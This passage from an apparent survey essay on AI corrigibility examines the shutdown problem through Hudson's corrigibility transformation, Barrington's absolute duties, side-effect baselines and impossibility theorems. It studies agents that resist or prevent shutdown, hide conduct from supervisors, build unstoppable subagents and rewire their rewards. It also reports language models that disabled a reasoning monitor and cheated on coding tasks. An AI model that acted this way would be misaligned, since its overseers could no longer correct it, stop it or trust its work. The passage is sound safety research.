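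Barrington describes a related oddity. Ronnie, who has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives, points a revolver at Amber. One of its hundred chambers is loaded. If that chamber is the next to fire, pulling the trigger kills her but saves many other people. Otherwise, pulling only frightens her. Ronnie should not pull if he knows whether the next chamber is loaded, whichever it is. But if he does not know, the 1 per cent risk of killing her rounds to 0, so he should pull for the chance to save many lives. This violates the *sure thing principle*. On this principle, if someone should do an act whichever way a fact turns out, they should also do it without knowing the fact. Barrington accepts the violation, since an absolutist does not judge acts by their outcomes alone.

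### Searching for what the rule misses

Soares and colleagues rejected explicit penalties because the agent would still search for influence that the penalties missed. They compare such designs to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. Their objection applies to penalties of any size, so it also applies to an absolute duty. The agent still prefers that the button not be pressed, and it gains from any influence that its duties do not cover. For example, if its duties forbid only blocking the button and lying about it, the agent could do its riskiest work when nobody is watching.

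Barrington concedes that the agent will be motivated to find loopholes, so designers must state the duties precisely and train the agent to follow them. He describes this as reducing corrigibility to the more general task of alignment. The approach helps designers who think it is easier to write a few narrow rules and train an agent to follow them than to balance two utility functions, but it does little for those who wanted corrigibility as a safeguard against errors in such rules.

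Barrington suggests two ways to train the agent. Designers could punish it for taking a forbidden risk even when the outcome is good, as they might punish a medical system for prescribing a painkiller that cures a headache but had a 50 per cent chance of killing the patient. Or they could train two modules, a maximiser that proposes acts and a vetoer that blocks those with too high a risk of breaching a duty. He argues that neither system would face pressure to become an ordinary maximiser, because breaching a duty would never earn more reward.

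But that holds only if the punishments and vetoes are accurate. In the two-module design, the maximiser learns to predict which acts the vetoer will block. It could use that knowledge to find a harmful act that the vetoer lets through, which is the kind of search Soares and colleagues wanted to avoid building.

### Making prevention pointless

Hudson also thinks that designers cannot list every way of preventing a shutdown request, so he tries to remove the agent's reason for preventing one. His *corrigibility transformation*, first published in October 2025 and revised in August 2026, turns almost any goal into a version that makes the agent accept correction. He treats shutdown as a kind of *goal update*, since giving an agent a new goal is much like shutting it down and replacing it with another agent.

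Hudson adapts the test from *AI Safety Gridworlds* in which a tile on the agent's route to a target can shut it down, and a button disables the tile. In his version, the tile sends a shutdown request that the agent may refuse. An ordinary agent walks straight to the target and refuses any request. If designers forbid refusal, it makes a detour to press the button. If they reward it for accepting requests, it circles back over the tile until it triggers one. Hudson wants an agent that walks straight to the target and stops if asked.

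The transformation has four steps:

1. Designers give the agent a costless way to reject updates. Every action *a* then comes in two versions, *a₀*, which rejects any update sent while the agent acts, and *a₁*, which accepts it.
2. They make the agent care only about its next reward. That reward is a forecast of how well the original goal *G* would go after the action, written Q_G(s, a), where *s* is the present state of the world.
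3. They score *a₁* as though the agent had chosen *a₀*, so accepting an update costs it nothing.
4. They add a small bonus δ for accepting, to break the tie.

The reward for an action is therefore

R_C(s, aᵢ) = Q_G(s, a₀) + δ · [i = 1],

where the bracket is 1 if the agent accepts updates and 0 if it rejects them. The second step would not be enough alone. A forecast of success under *G* is lower for an agent that is about to be shut down, so preventing requests would still pay. The free refusal changes this, because an agent that can simply say no has no reason to spend anything on preventing the question.

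In Hudson's gridworld experiments, the reward for reaching the target is 32 and loses 5 per cent of its value with each step. The tile has a 90 per cent chance of sending a request, and the bonus is 8. If the straight route takes ten steps and the detour adds four, the values are roughly as follows.

| Route and response | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
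| Straight, reject | 19.2 | 19.2 |
| Straight, accept | 1.9 | 27.2 |
| Disabling button first, reject | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| Disabling button first, accept | 15.6 | 23.6 |

Under the original goal, the best choice is to go straight and refuse. If designers remove the two rows with refusals, the best remaining choice is the detour. After the transformation, the agent goes straight and accepts. Any positive δ gives this result, whereas designers had to find the right value of *s*. The agent gets the bonus for being willing to accept, whether or not a request comes, so it has no reason to provoke one.

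The transformation also removes the reason to manage the news. In the coin example, a press has no effect on an agent that rejects it, so the task is worth 5 with or without the mechanical arm. *Defining corrigible and useful goals*, Hudson's earlier online account, stresses that the agent need not believe anything false, since it really can refuse. He contrasts this with asking an agent to assume that it will survive after someone has pressed a button that reliably shuts it down. The few situations in which it would survive are strange ones, such as living in a simulation, and forecasts based on them are very unreliable.

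### The definition and the theorem

Hudson calls a goal *corrigible* if the agent's best actions would stay the same in a world where requested updates failed to take effect. Let *P* describe how the world responds to the agent's actions, and let *P_C* be the same except that, in some set *C* of states, the agent keeps its goal through any update sent by a designated channel. The goal is corrigible if, in every state and for every choice of *C*,

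{best actions under P} = {best actions under P_C}.

Designated channels are the routes designers have chosen for sending corrections. Under the definition, the agent never chooses an action in order to avoid a correction sent through these channels.

In the running example with *s* = 0, the agent's best option is Prevent. If a press had no effect, its best option would be Leave, which would be worth 10 against 9 for the others, so the goal is not corrigible. With *s* = 20, the best option is Press, but it would again be Leave if a press had no effect, so this goal is not corrigible either. The definition therefore excludes goals that favour causing a shutdown as well as goals that favour preventing one.

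Hudson's main result, Theorem 3.1, has two parts. The first is that the transformed goal is corrigible if *G* is *basic*, meaning that *G* assigns no intrinsic value to which goal the agent has. This holds because every action's reward is calculated as if the agent rejects updates, so the rewards and the best actions are the same in a world where updates fail.

The second part concerns performance and requires that an action have the same effects on the world whatever goal the agent has. Then an agent with the transformed goal can do everything that an optimal agent with goal *G* would do, except that it accepts updates, so it does equally well by the standards of *G* until the first request arrives. The condition fails if people treat agents differently because of their goals, but Hudson expects people to cooperate more readily with a corrigible agent, which would help the agent.

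He also proves that, under the same condition, no other corrigible goal does better by the standards of *G*, and that the transformed agent will let people interrupt it partway through an action. If the agent has a rich enough set of actions, only goals that reward the choice itself, whatever its results, can make it interruptible in this way. Barrington arrives at a similar idea from ethics, since his training method also rewards the agent's choice rather than its results.

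The transformed agent is guaranteed equal performance because it plans as though no update will ever take effect. Like a utility-indifferent agent, it will not prepare for a shutdown or use any resources to repair a broken shutdown button.

### Experiments on small boards and language models

Hudson trained neural-network agents on a board with two shutdown tiles. Each tile had a 90 per cent chance of stopping the agent and could be disabled with its own button. Only one tile was a designated channel. The agent was meant to disable the other tile, walk to the target and accept any shutdown request from the designated one. Hudson compared the transformation with an ordinary reward, a small or large extra reward for accepting shutdown, and an agent that could not refuse, training each 64 times.

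With both tiles active, the transformed agents accepted shutdown in 89 per cent of runs, about as often as a request would be made. None of the other groups accepted in more than 10 per cent of runs. The ordinary agents refused a request in 78 per cent of runs. The agents that could not refuse disabled the designated tile in 62.5 per cent of runs, so removing the option to refuse led them to prevent the request instead. When neither tile could stop them, the transformed agents always reached the target.

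Some of the difference reflects how easy each reward was to learn from. Agents that received 128 for accepting shutdown, four times the reward for reaching the target, should have accepted whenever they could and circled back if no request came, but they accepted in under 10 per cent of runs. All the agents had first practised on examples that rejected shutdown, and the later training may have been too short to change that habit.

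In a second experiment, agents earned reward for picking ripe and unripe fruit. If an agent picked unripe fruit under supervision, it usually received an update that would make it pick only ripe fruit. On the boards with the most fruit, ordinary agents rejected the update in 95 per cent of runs, while the transformed agents accepted it in 98 per cent. Agents that could not reject the update learned to avoid supervised fruit, picking 0.33 pieces per run on average, compared with 7.82 for the ordinary agents. This hid the conduct that would have led people to correct them. A large reward for accepting updates worked almost as well as the transformation on these boards, but the gap was wider where fruit was scarce.

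Hudson also gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and told them that a monitor would read their reasoning and stop any run in which it detected an intention to cheat. When he offered them a way to switch off the monitor, they usually took it. When he instead told them to act as though they would switch it off, without doing so, they almost never switched it off, and attempts to disguise their reasoning nearly disappeared. They still cheated on most tasks, as the design predicts, because the transformation leaves the original goal in place. Since this prompt directly told the models not to disable the monitor, the result shows only that they could follow a description of the transformed goal. Hudson leaves the question of whether training could give them that goal for future work.

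### Prevention that costs nothing

The free option to refuse removes the agent's reason to give up utility for prevention, but it does not discourage prevention that involves no loss of utility. Hudson acknowledges this in a footnote and, much as Holtman did, recommends building update channels so that the agent always loses at least a little utility by disrupting them.

It is harder to stop an agent from preventing shutdown when doing so also brings it some other gain. In the cable example, the transformed agent cuts the button's wiring because the gain of 0.1 counts just as much when it assumes that it will reject updates. The goal is still corrigible by Hudson's definition, since the agent would cut the same wire if the button did nothing. The definition covers only why the agent acts, so judging whether it interfered requires a separate test of the act itself. Hudson accepts that agents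 may prevent shutdown as a side effect and suggests combining his method with work on cautious agents. He also notes that an agent may do serious damage before anyone sends an update.

The refusal must also be reliable. Suppose that in the running example, with *s* = 0, the agent sometimes shuts down even after rejecting a request. If interfering lowers its payoff by 1, Prevent becomes its best option once refusal fails more than about 32 per cent of the time. If interfering lowers its payoff by 0.1, the limit is about 3 per cent. The less the agent loses by interfering, the more reliable refusal has to be. To fix this, *Defining corrigible and useful goals* suggests basing the forecast on cases where the refusal succeeds.

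### Which requests count

A transformed agent accepts corrections only from designated channels. In the first experiment, the intended behaviour included disabling a working shutdown tile. Hudson limits the channels because an agent that was indifferent to every shutdown might act recklessly, and an adversary could exploit it. But the agent keeps its original reason to resist shutdown through any other channel. If an engineer tries to pull a plug that her colleagues forgot to designate, the agent has the same motive to stop her as an ordinary maximiser would.

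His online account recommends many overlapping channels, including several buttons, a code phrase, a time limit, and a switch that shuts the agent down if someone disrupts any of the others. The agent could also be required to stop if it predicts more than a set number of deaths in the next hour. Hudson expects the agent to resist other channels less if it believes that people will try the designated ones first, and he notes that people could use a designated channel to halt an attempt to seize power. Both replies assume that at least one designated channel keeps working and that somebody notices the problem in time.

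Who controls the designated channels also matters. Hudson warns that corrigibility would let people replace a widely beneficial goal with one that serves private interests.

### One step at a time

The agent does not gain from surviving because it cares only about its next reward. It receives that reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so the action cannot raise the reward by tampering with the agent's goal or the forecast. The future matters to the agent only through the forecast, which designers cannot calculate exactly in realistic settings, so Hudson would train a second output of the same neural network, called a *critic*, to estimate the forecast.

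The critic has to learn what happens after a refusal, so some refusals must succeed during training. Hudson conjectures that designers could reduce the frequency of these successes towards zero. A reader of the online account objected that the agent would first need many training steps in a world where it resists correction, which seems feasible only in a simulation. Hudson replied that a pretrained model would shorten this stage, and that training any very capable system outside a simulation raises similar difficulties. He also worries that a critic rewarded for accuracy might steer the agent towards actions that are easy to predict. He proposes having two critics compete so that neither gains from influencing the agent's choice.

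Hudson also assumes that the agent follows *causal decision theory*, which judges an action only by what it brings about. An agent that saw its choice as settling what it does in every similar situation might not treat each step separately, and the short horizon might then no longer remove its interest in surviving. The same reader argued that language models can follow other decision theories, and that reinforcement learning shapes a whole policy more than single decisions. Hudson expects ordinary training to favour causal reasoning and would train for it directly if necessary, but he worries that the result would not be robust.

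### Agents that build other agents

The basic transformation does not protect against disobedient subagents. In the construction example, the transformed agent would write the disobedient software to gain 0.01, as a utility-indifferent agent would.

Hudson's extension lets the agent reject updates to itself, to everything it creates, and to everything those creations create. Its reward is calculated as if it rejects them all, so it gains nothing from making its subagents unstoppable. The agent still loses some value by making them obedient, so Hudson adds a penalty for creating agents that do not pass on corrigibility. The penalty is larger than any difference in value between actions, so saving 0.01 could never justify creating such an agent. Theorem 3.6 shows that the resulting goal is corrigible and never favours creating these agents.

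The proof assumes a known list of the actions that create agents. Hudson has no general definition of creating an agent, and suggests that for now the list could consist of actions that train a neural network on a goal that is not corrigible. The construction software would not be on that list, because the agent writes it directly. The design therefore relies again on the kind of penalties that Soares and colleagues rejected, although the agent has less to gain from a loophole here. It would save the resources a stop function requires, whereas the agent Soares and colleagues considered would preserve its own goal.

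The extension also requires each agent to be able to veto updates to its descendants, which Hudson's online account describes as an engineering challenge. Updating one agent would require the consent of all its active ancestors. If even one ancestor refused because its own training had failed, the descendant would keep its old goal.

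## The baseline against which interference is measured

Preventing shutdown means making it less likely than it would otherwise have been, so a rule against preventing shutdown must define "otherwise". Hudson's agent cuts the button's wiring to lay a cable and passes his test, but the cut would count as interference if the baseline were an intact wire.

In their Theorem 1, Soares and colleagues compare a manipulative action with a "default" action, without explaining which action is the default. They warn that giving up task value to lower the chance of a press is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. The agent that reassures its programmers by making a subagent obedient gives up task value in this way without manipulating anyone, while the agent that removes the arm set to press the button after heads prevents a press and gives up nothing. These gaps don't affect the theorem,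 which needs only one clear example of manipulation, but they matter for a definition of interference.

### Three cases and four baselines

In each of the following cases, the chance of a press is 0.4 on one course of events and 0.1 on another.

In each of three cases, the chance that operators press the shutdown button falls from 0.4 to 0.1. In the first, the chance would be 0.4 if the agent were idle or careless, but it falls because the agent works well and the operators are pleased with it. In the second, the agent has always sent a daily status report, and the faults it lists there keep the chance at 0.4 until it stops sending the reports. In the third, the room with the button has a new door that locks at six o'clock unless the agent presses a release. The agent has never pressed it and does not do so now, so few people can get in after six.

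One could compare the agent's conduct with doing nothing, with its usual policy, with a default its designers wrote down, or with what it would do if its actions could not affect the shutdown request.

| The agent's conduct | Compared with doing nothing | Compared with its usual policy | Compared with a designated default | Compared with a world where it cannot affect the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
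| Works well | Prevents | Does not interfere | Does not interfere if the default is to work well | Does not interfere |
| Stops reporting | Does not interfere | Prevents | Prevents if the default is to report | Does not interfere if reports take any time |
| Lets the door lock | Does not interfere | Does not interfere | Prevents if the default is to press the release | Does not interfere if the release takes any time |

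Doing nothing, the seemingly natural baseline, gives strange results. Good work counts as preventing shutdown, while silence counts as harmless because an idle agent sends no reports either. Pressing the door release would raise the chance that the shutdown button is pressed from 0.1 to 0.4, so it would count as causing shutdown, and an agent forbidden to cause shutdown would have to let the door lock. Thorstad avoids this last result by dropping the ban on causing shutdown.

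Using the agent's usual policy as the baseline gives a better answer about the reports, but only because the agent usually made them. If an agent had never reported anything, its failure to report would not count as interference under this baseline.

Designers who write down "work well, report daily and keep the door open" get the verdicts that most people would probably give in all three cases, but only because they built those verdicts into the list. The list does not cover cases they did not foresee, such as a fault that the report form has no space for.

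If the agent's actions cannot affect the shutdown request, the agent still works well because that serves its task, but it stops reporting if reports take any time. Suppose the task is worth 10 without reports and 9.9 with them, and shutdown is worth 0. Under a path-specific objective, designers could choose daily reporting as the default action, which fixes the probability that the shutdown button is pressed at 0.4. Not reporting then scores 0.6 × 10 = 6 and reporting scores 0.6 × 9.9 = 5.94, so the agent still stops reporting. The default determines the probability the agent uses in planning, but gives it no reason to take the default action.

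### Penalties for side effects

Researchers have experimentally compared several baselines for measuring side effects, the unwanted changes an agent makes while doing its task. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) reduce the agent's reward according to how far the world has moved from a baseline state. They tested three baseline states on small simulated boards.

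One possible baseline is the state in which the agent started. In one test of this baseline, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, and the agent can reach its goal just as quickly whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. Once the person has eaten the sushi, the agent can't return to the starting state, so two of the three penalties tested led it to take the dish away. Similarly, an agent with a shutdown button would try to keep its operators as they were on the first day. If news of an accident elsewhere raised the chance that they would press the button from 0.4 to 0.7, the agent would have a reason to calm them down.

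The *inaction* baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. It removes the incentive to take the sushi, but it creates an incentive for what Krakovna and colleagues call *offsetting*. Their agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt that would have carried it to its destruction. The vase breaks in the world where the agent did nothing, so the agent was penalized for as long as the vase stayed intact. Under many of the penalties, it took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt. An agent whose good work had lowered the chance of a press from 0.4 to 0.1 would likewise have a reason to alarm its operators until the chance was back at 0.4.

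The *stepwise inaction* baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. The agent is penalized for a change once, when it makes it, and so has no reason to undo it later. In the experiments of Krakovna and colleagues, this baseline avoided both bad incentives. But it can still favor careless work over good work. Suppose good work is worth 10 and changes the chance of a press by 0.3, while careless work is worth 8 and leaves the chance where idleness would. If the penalty is 10 times the change, good work scores 10 − 10 × 0.3 = 7 and careless work scores 8, so the agent works carelessly.

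They also point out that doing nothing can be disastrous. If an agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash, so compared with that outcome, the agent incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. The same problem arises with the self-locking door. It will lock at six in any case, so an agent that bolts it at six changes nothing by this measure.

Shutdown raises a further difficulty, because doing nothing may be exactly what leads to it. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, penalise an action *a* in state *s* by

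Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

where Qᵢ is how well the agent could still do by the standards of some other goal *i*, and ∅ is doing nothing. The other goals can be random, and in one test five were enough to keep the agent from doing damage. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, an agent that hides in the factory becomes better able to pursue every goal than it would have been in the baseline. A penalty on lost ability alone would let it hide for free, so Turner and colleagues count gains as well as losses.

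In tests by Krakovna and colleagues using the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for lost ability disabled their off-switch, while agents penalized for any difference from the baseline left it alone. But penalizing any difference also discourages changes that people want.

### Moving the baseline in advance

An agent that knows its baseline may be able to change it before anyone makes the comparison. The agent's usual policy is the easiest baseline to change. If the agent cuts a little more from its reports each week, so that the chance of someone pressing the shutdown button falls by 0.01 a week, that chance drops from 0.4 to 0.1 in thirty weeks, and no week looks unusual compared with the one before.

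The stepwise baseline changes at every step, so it can miss delayed effects of the agent's earlier actions. Suppose the agent installs the self-locking door at noon. The installation may look harmless because nothing has locked yet, and by six the locked door is part of what happens when the agent does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues describe the same problem with an agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt. Their remedy is to compare what follows from acting and from not acting, with the agent doing nothing afterward in both cases. The agent is then penalized at noon for the lock.

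Turner and colleagues show how much the baseline matters for an off-switch. In their example, the agent shuts down unless it disables the switch within the first two steps, and its only other goal is to stay on. With their usual discount of 0.996 per step, disabling the switch immediately gives that goal a value of 250. Doing nothing gives it 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the second step. The penalty is therefore 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would make it 250. Their model-free agent failed the off-switch test for this reason.

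Looking further ahead helps, but the agent can delay its interference until after the last step checked. Krakovna and colleagues note that comparing the two courses at a single later step misses whatever happens after it, so they add up the differences at all later steps, with weights that shrink over time. If each step counts for 0.99 of the one before, a lock that takes effect after 500 steps gets about 0.7 per cent of the weight it would have if it took effect immediately.

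*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) makes two changes to the penalty of Turner and colleagues, neither of which concerns the baseline. It replaces the Q-values with more general scores and adjusts the penalty weight as the agent runs, which gives formal guarantees on how often violations occur.

A baseline in which the agent never acted is harder for the agent to change, since it contains none of the agent's conduct. But it becomes harder to estimate over time, because after a year nobody knows what operators who had never worked with the agent would be inclined to do. The definition of a designated default stays the same, but its effects can change. For example, a default of answering every question from the operators protects them very little once the agent has spent months giving answers so long and dull that they have stopped asking.

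### What the agent meant to do

A definition based on the agent's reasons can still require a choice of what to compare its action with. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) proposes that an agent intends to affect an outcome if some alternative action would be at least as good with that outcome fixed at the value the agent's own action would give it. If the agent acts for several reasons, the definition uses the smallest set of outcomes that has to be fixed. The modeller chooses the *reference set* from which the alternatives are taken.

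Whether a result counts as intended depends on the set of alternatives used for comparison. In one example, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is having no job, he intended both results. If the alternative is another job that pays the same and would have pleased his parents, he intended only to impress his girlfriend.

The running example behaves the same way. With *s* = 8, the agent chooses Leave, which is worth 9.2. Suppose the reference set contains only Prevent. Without its cost, Prevent would be worth 9.8, so the cost alone explains the agent's choice, and the agent did not intend to affect the button. Now suppose the set contains only Press. Press would be worth 8.2 without its cost, and 8.6 with its cost but with the chance of a press held at 0.4. It becomes as good as Leave only if the cost is removed and the chance is also held at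 0.4. The agent therefore intended to keep the chance of a press at 0.4 rather than 0.9. Leaving the button alone, the standard example of not interfering, is an intentional influence on the button relative to Press but not relative to Prevent.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow a reference set to include whatever society regards as the moral choice. They also note that the set must contain another action if the agent took the default. For example, if an agent does nothing as the door locks, its inaction must be compared with something else. A modeller who adds "press the release" to the set has already decided that the agent ought to have considered it.

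Comparing an action with every alternative does not solve the problem either. Their measure of blame makes this comparison. Before any allowance for cost, blame is the largest amount by which the action makes a bad outcome more likely than some alternative would. The probability that nobody presses the button is 0.5 higher under Leave than under Press, and the probability that somebody presses it is 0.3 higher under Leave than under Prevent. An agent that chooses Leave is therefore open to blame whichever of the two outcomes people regard as bad.

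In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) revise the earlier definition so that an agent can no longer intend an outcome that would occur whatever it did. They keep the reference set. In one of their examples, a robot resists being switched off so that it can fetch coffee. They count the resistance as intended because the robot would not resist if it were sure to stay on.

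It handles the silent agent better than a world with a fixed request does. Silence is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 to an agent with *s* = 0. If the chance of a press were 0.1 whether or not the agent reported, reporting would be worth 8.91, so the agent would still stay silent to save time. If reporting took no time but still raised the chance of a press to 0.4, it would be worth only 6. Reporting is worth as much as silence only if both the time and the chance of a press are fixed at their values under silence. The agent therefore intended both to save time and to make a press less likely, and the small saving of time does not excuse its silence.

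Good work is less straightforward because the agent's intention depends on which variables the model includes. The same agent gets 9 from good work and 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 from careless work. If one variable for the quality of the work affects both the task and the operators, fixing it makes careless work worth 9 too, so the agent intended only to work well. If the model also has a separate variable for what the task gains from that quality, careless work is worth 6 with that variable fixed, 7.2 with the press fixed, and 9 only with both fixed. The agent then also intended to lower the chance of a press. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find the same effect with a student who studies for good grades and a job, and they accept that intention depends on the choice of variables.

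Ward and colleagues also offer a test that needs no access to the agent's goals. An observer guarantees an outcome and sees whether the agent changes its behaviour. When a user wrote to GPT-4 about a possible heart attack, it told him to call for help. When he added that an ambulance was on the way, it gave different advice, so by this test it had intended him to get an ambulance. The test can mislead, however. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it, which, taken at face value, means it had intended to teach him.

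For a shutdown button, an observer could assure the agent that its reports will not affect the chance of a press, then see whether it resumes reporting. The silent agent in the example would stay silent, because silence still saves time. To catch it, the observer would have to fix both the chance of a press and the time saved, and Ward and colleagues concede that checking every relevant combination is infeasible in practice. Intention also depends on what the agent believes. If an agent does not know that its operators rely on its reports, it cannot withhold them with the intention of preventing a press, although its silence has the same effect.

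### Where the definitions keep their baselines

Most of the definitions of non-interference contain a baseline, though few of them present it as one.

| Definition or design | Baseline | Can the agent move it by acting earlier? |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative action (Soares and colleagues) | An unexplained "default" action | Depends on what the default is |
| Prevent and Press (Thornley, Thorstad) | The option named Leave, with a given chance of a press | Yes, by changing that chance beforehand |
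| Path-specific objective (Farquhar and colleagues) | The course of events after a chosen default action | Not if the estimate ignores the agent's actions |
| Corrigible goal (Hudson) | A world where requested updates do not take effect | Not by affecting whether requests come |
| Vigilance (Carey and Everitt) | A forced shutdown, given what the human can see | Yes, by changing what she sees |
| Non-obstruction (Carey and Everitt) | A forced shutdown after the agent's early action | Yes, by making shutdown worse |
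| Caution (Carey and Everitt) | The level of utility that counts as zero | No, but the designers can set it too low |

Thornley's Neutrality is absent from the table because the rule compares the agent's options with one another without designating any of them as Leave. In the running example it selects Leave, but in the case of the reports it selects silence, which is worth more if the run is long and no less if it is short. Thornley can describe such an agent as neither hindering nor helping only if falling silent does not count as hindering, and the rule does not specify whether it does.

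Obeying a shutdown request needs no baseline either, because once designers have settled what shutting down involves, obedience depends only on what the agent does after the request. Refusing to shut down is therefore much easier to define than preventing shutdown.

Caution protects people only down to the level of utility that the designers set as zero. Suppose a town's power supply is worth 30 to its residents before an agent arrives, and zero is set at the bare minimum they can accept. The agent reorganises the supply so that it is worth 25 with the agent running and 2 without it. The residents have no reason to ask for a shutdown, the agent would stop if they did, and stopping would leave them above zero, so the agent is shutdown instructable. If the designers had set zero at the town's original 30, shutting the agent down would be worth −28, and the agent would not be shutdown instructable.

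## What the impossibility and instability results prove

A baseline defines what it means for an agent to leave its shutdown button alone, but doesn't show whether anyone can build a capable agent that does so. Several theorems seem to show that nobody can. Some apply to a single design, some apply to every agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms, and others limit what a checker can determine about an arbitrary program.

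### What each result assumes

| Result | Scope | Main assumption | Who rejects the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed utility for shutdown, or a compensating payment, gives the agent bad incentives (Soares and colleagues) | Two designs | The designer combines *U_N* and *U_S* in one of these two ways | Causal indifference and Hudson's transformation combine goals differently |
| An agent that prefers no press prevents one, and an agent that prefers a press causes one (Thornley) | All agents that satisfy six axioms | The agent has such a preference and does not mind tampering as such | Thornley's POST agent lacks the preference, and Barrington's agent has a duty not to tamper |
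| No agent is both useful and reliably open to shutdown (*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*) | All agents that satisfy an independence axiom | The value of shutting down does not depend on the human's instruction | The same paper's proposal makes it depend on the instruction |
| A robot that is certain of its plan defers only to a perfect judge (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues) | All robots in the off-switch game | The robot cares only about how well the plan turns out | Ranked objectives give deference a value of its own |
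| No program can pick out every agent that will ever misbehave (*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*) | All checkers | The checker must judge every agent over unlimited time | Designers who need to certify only some agents, or only a limited period |

The failure of one design is evidence against only that design, whereas the axiomatic results apply to every agent that satisfies the axioms, however its designers built it. But a designer who can train an agent to violate any one of the axioms can avoid these results.

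In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon first assume the independence axiom, under which the human's preferences about shutdown are independent of her preferences about the task. The agent's utility is then the sum of one number for the task and another for staying on. If staying on adds 3, it adds 3 whether she has said "stop" or "carry on", so the agent has as much reason to evade the first order as to follow the second. This problem disappears if the number for staying on depends on what she said, but Benavoli and colleagues warn that an agent would find that dependence hard to learn from data about people's preferences.

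They then consider how much the agent should lose by evading an order to stop. A valuable enough task outweighs any finite penalty, as with Holtman's bribed agent, so they conclude that the loss must be infinitely larger than any gain from the task. Because no ordinary utility scale allows this, they rank the shutdown instruction above every other objective, much as Barrington ranks duties above results. But an infinite loss is necessary only if the task's value has no upper limit. If no task could be worth more than 1,000, a loss of 1,001 would be enough.

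### Whether the five desiderata conflict

Nobody has proved that the five desiderata of Soares and colleagues cannot all be satisfied together. In their 2015 paper, they wrote only that they "do not yet know of a solution". On the strictest reading, the fifth desideratum conflicts with the fourth, as the construction software example showed, but on a looser reading, Holtman claims to prove that all five can be satisfied in non-hostile worlds.

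A proposition in Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* comes closest to a general impossibility proof. It states that no single reward function can satisfy all five desiderata in every environment of a certain class. In these environments, one action switches the agent off, after which it earns nothing, and another rewires its reward, replacing every later reward with a constant more than twice as large as the best ordinary one. Suppose the best ordinary reward is 1 per step, the constant is 3, and the agent values the reward at each step 0.9 times as much as the same reward one step earlier. Ordinary work is then worth at most 10 and rewiring is worth 30, so the agent rewires itself and abandons the task.

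This proof assumes that the agent maximises the rewards it actually receives, whatever produces them. Holtman's agent instead judges a change to its reward function by its present function, so it would refuse any change that didn't bring more of what it already values. The proposition therefore shows that one common kind of reward maximiser fails in worlds that let it tamper with its rewards, not that the desiderata contradict one another.

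### How small an error breaks the balance

Even if a neutral agent is possible, designers may not be able to set its value for shutdown exactly. In the running example, the agent leaves the button alone only if the value of shutdown, *s*, lies between 10 − 3*c* and 10 + 0.2*c*, where *c* is the utility the agent loses by interfering. Suppose training aims for *s* = 10 but produces values that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, so about two-thirds of agents end up between 8 and 12.

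| Cost of interfering | Values of *s* for which Leave is best | Agents that choose Leave | Agents that choose Prevent | Agents that choose Press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 to 10.2 | 47% | 7% | 46% |
| 0.1 | 9.7 to 10.02 | 6% | 44% | 50% |

For small costs, the share of agents that choose Leave falls in proportion to the cost, so at a cost of 0.01 it is about 0.6 per cent. If the designers aim for the middle of the window instead of 10, the share rises to 58 per cent at a cost of 1 but stays at about 6 per cent at a cost of 0.1. To get 95 per cent of agents to choose Leave at a cost of 0.1, they would have to cut the standard deviation from 2 to about 0.08.

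Designs that do not depend on the right value of *s* can still have little room for error. Under utility indifference, suppose the agent miscalculates the compensating utility by the same amount for every option. If interfering lowers its utility by 1, it still chooses Leave when the compensation is up to 3.3 too low or 2 too high. If interfering lowers its utility by 0.1, those limits shrink to 0.33 and 0.2. Under an imperfect path-specific objective, the agent counts a fraction of its real influence on the press. With *s* = 0, it chooses Prevent once that fraction exceeds 22 per cent if interfering lowers its utility by 1, or 2 per cent if interfering lowers it by 0.1.

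These figures describe an agent that acts on any gain, however small, and has no other reason to leave the button alone. If the agent also mildly dislikes tampering, so that tampering loses it 0.5 on top of the original loss of 0.1, the share that chooses Leave rises from 6 to 53 per cent. But if the values of the task and shutdown, their spread and the original loss all grow tenfold while the dislike stays at 0.5, the share falls to 12 per cent. A mild dislike therefore protects the button mainly when little is at stake.

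### Goals that fit the training equally well

An agent can also learn a goal that fits its training perfectly but is wrong elsewhere. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) defines the *training-compatible goal set* as all the goals under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. For example, in the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" were both compatible with training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

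Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a state unlike any it met in training, where one action shuts it down and the others lead to more unfamiliar states. They represent a goal as a list of rewards, one for each state. Since the agent never visited the new states in training, swapping their rewards doesn't affect how well the goal fits the training.

Their proof depends on such swaps. The agent can enter the shutdown state only once, but it can return to some other states repeatedly. If it values each step at 0.9 times the one before, occupying the same state at every step is worth ten times that state's reward. If that state has a reward of 1 and shutdown has a reward of 20, staying on is worth 10, so the agent shuts down. After the two rewards are swapped, staying on is worth 200 and shutdown is worth 1, so the agent stays on.

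If the agent can revisit *n* states often enough, each goal that favours shutdown can be matched with *n* goals that favour staying on. No two shutdown goals share a match, so at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals favour staying on, or 90 per cent if *n* is 9. The more patient the agent is, the more states qualify.

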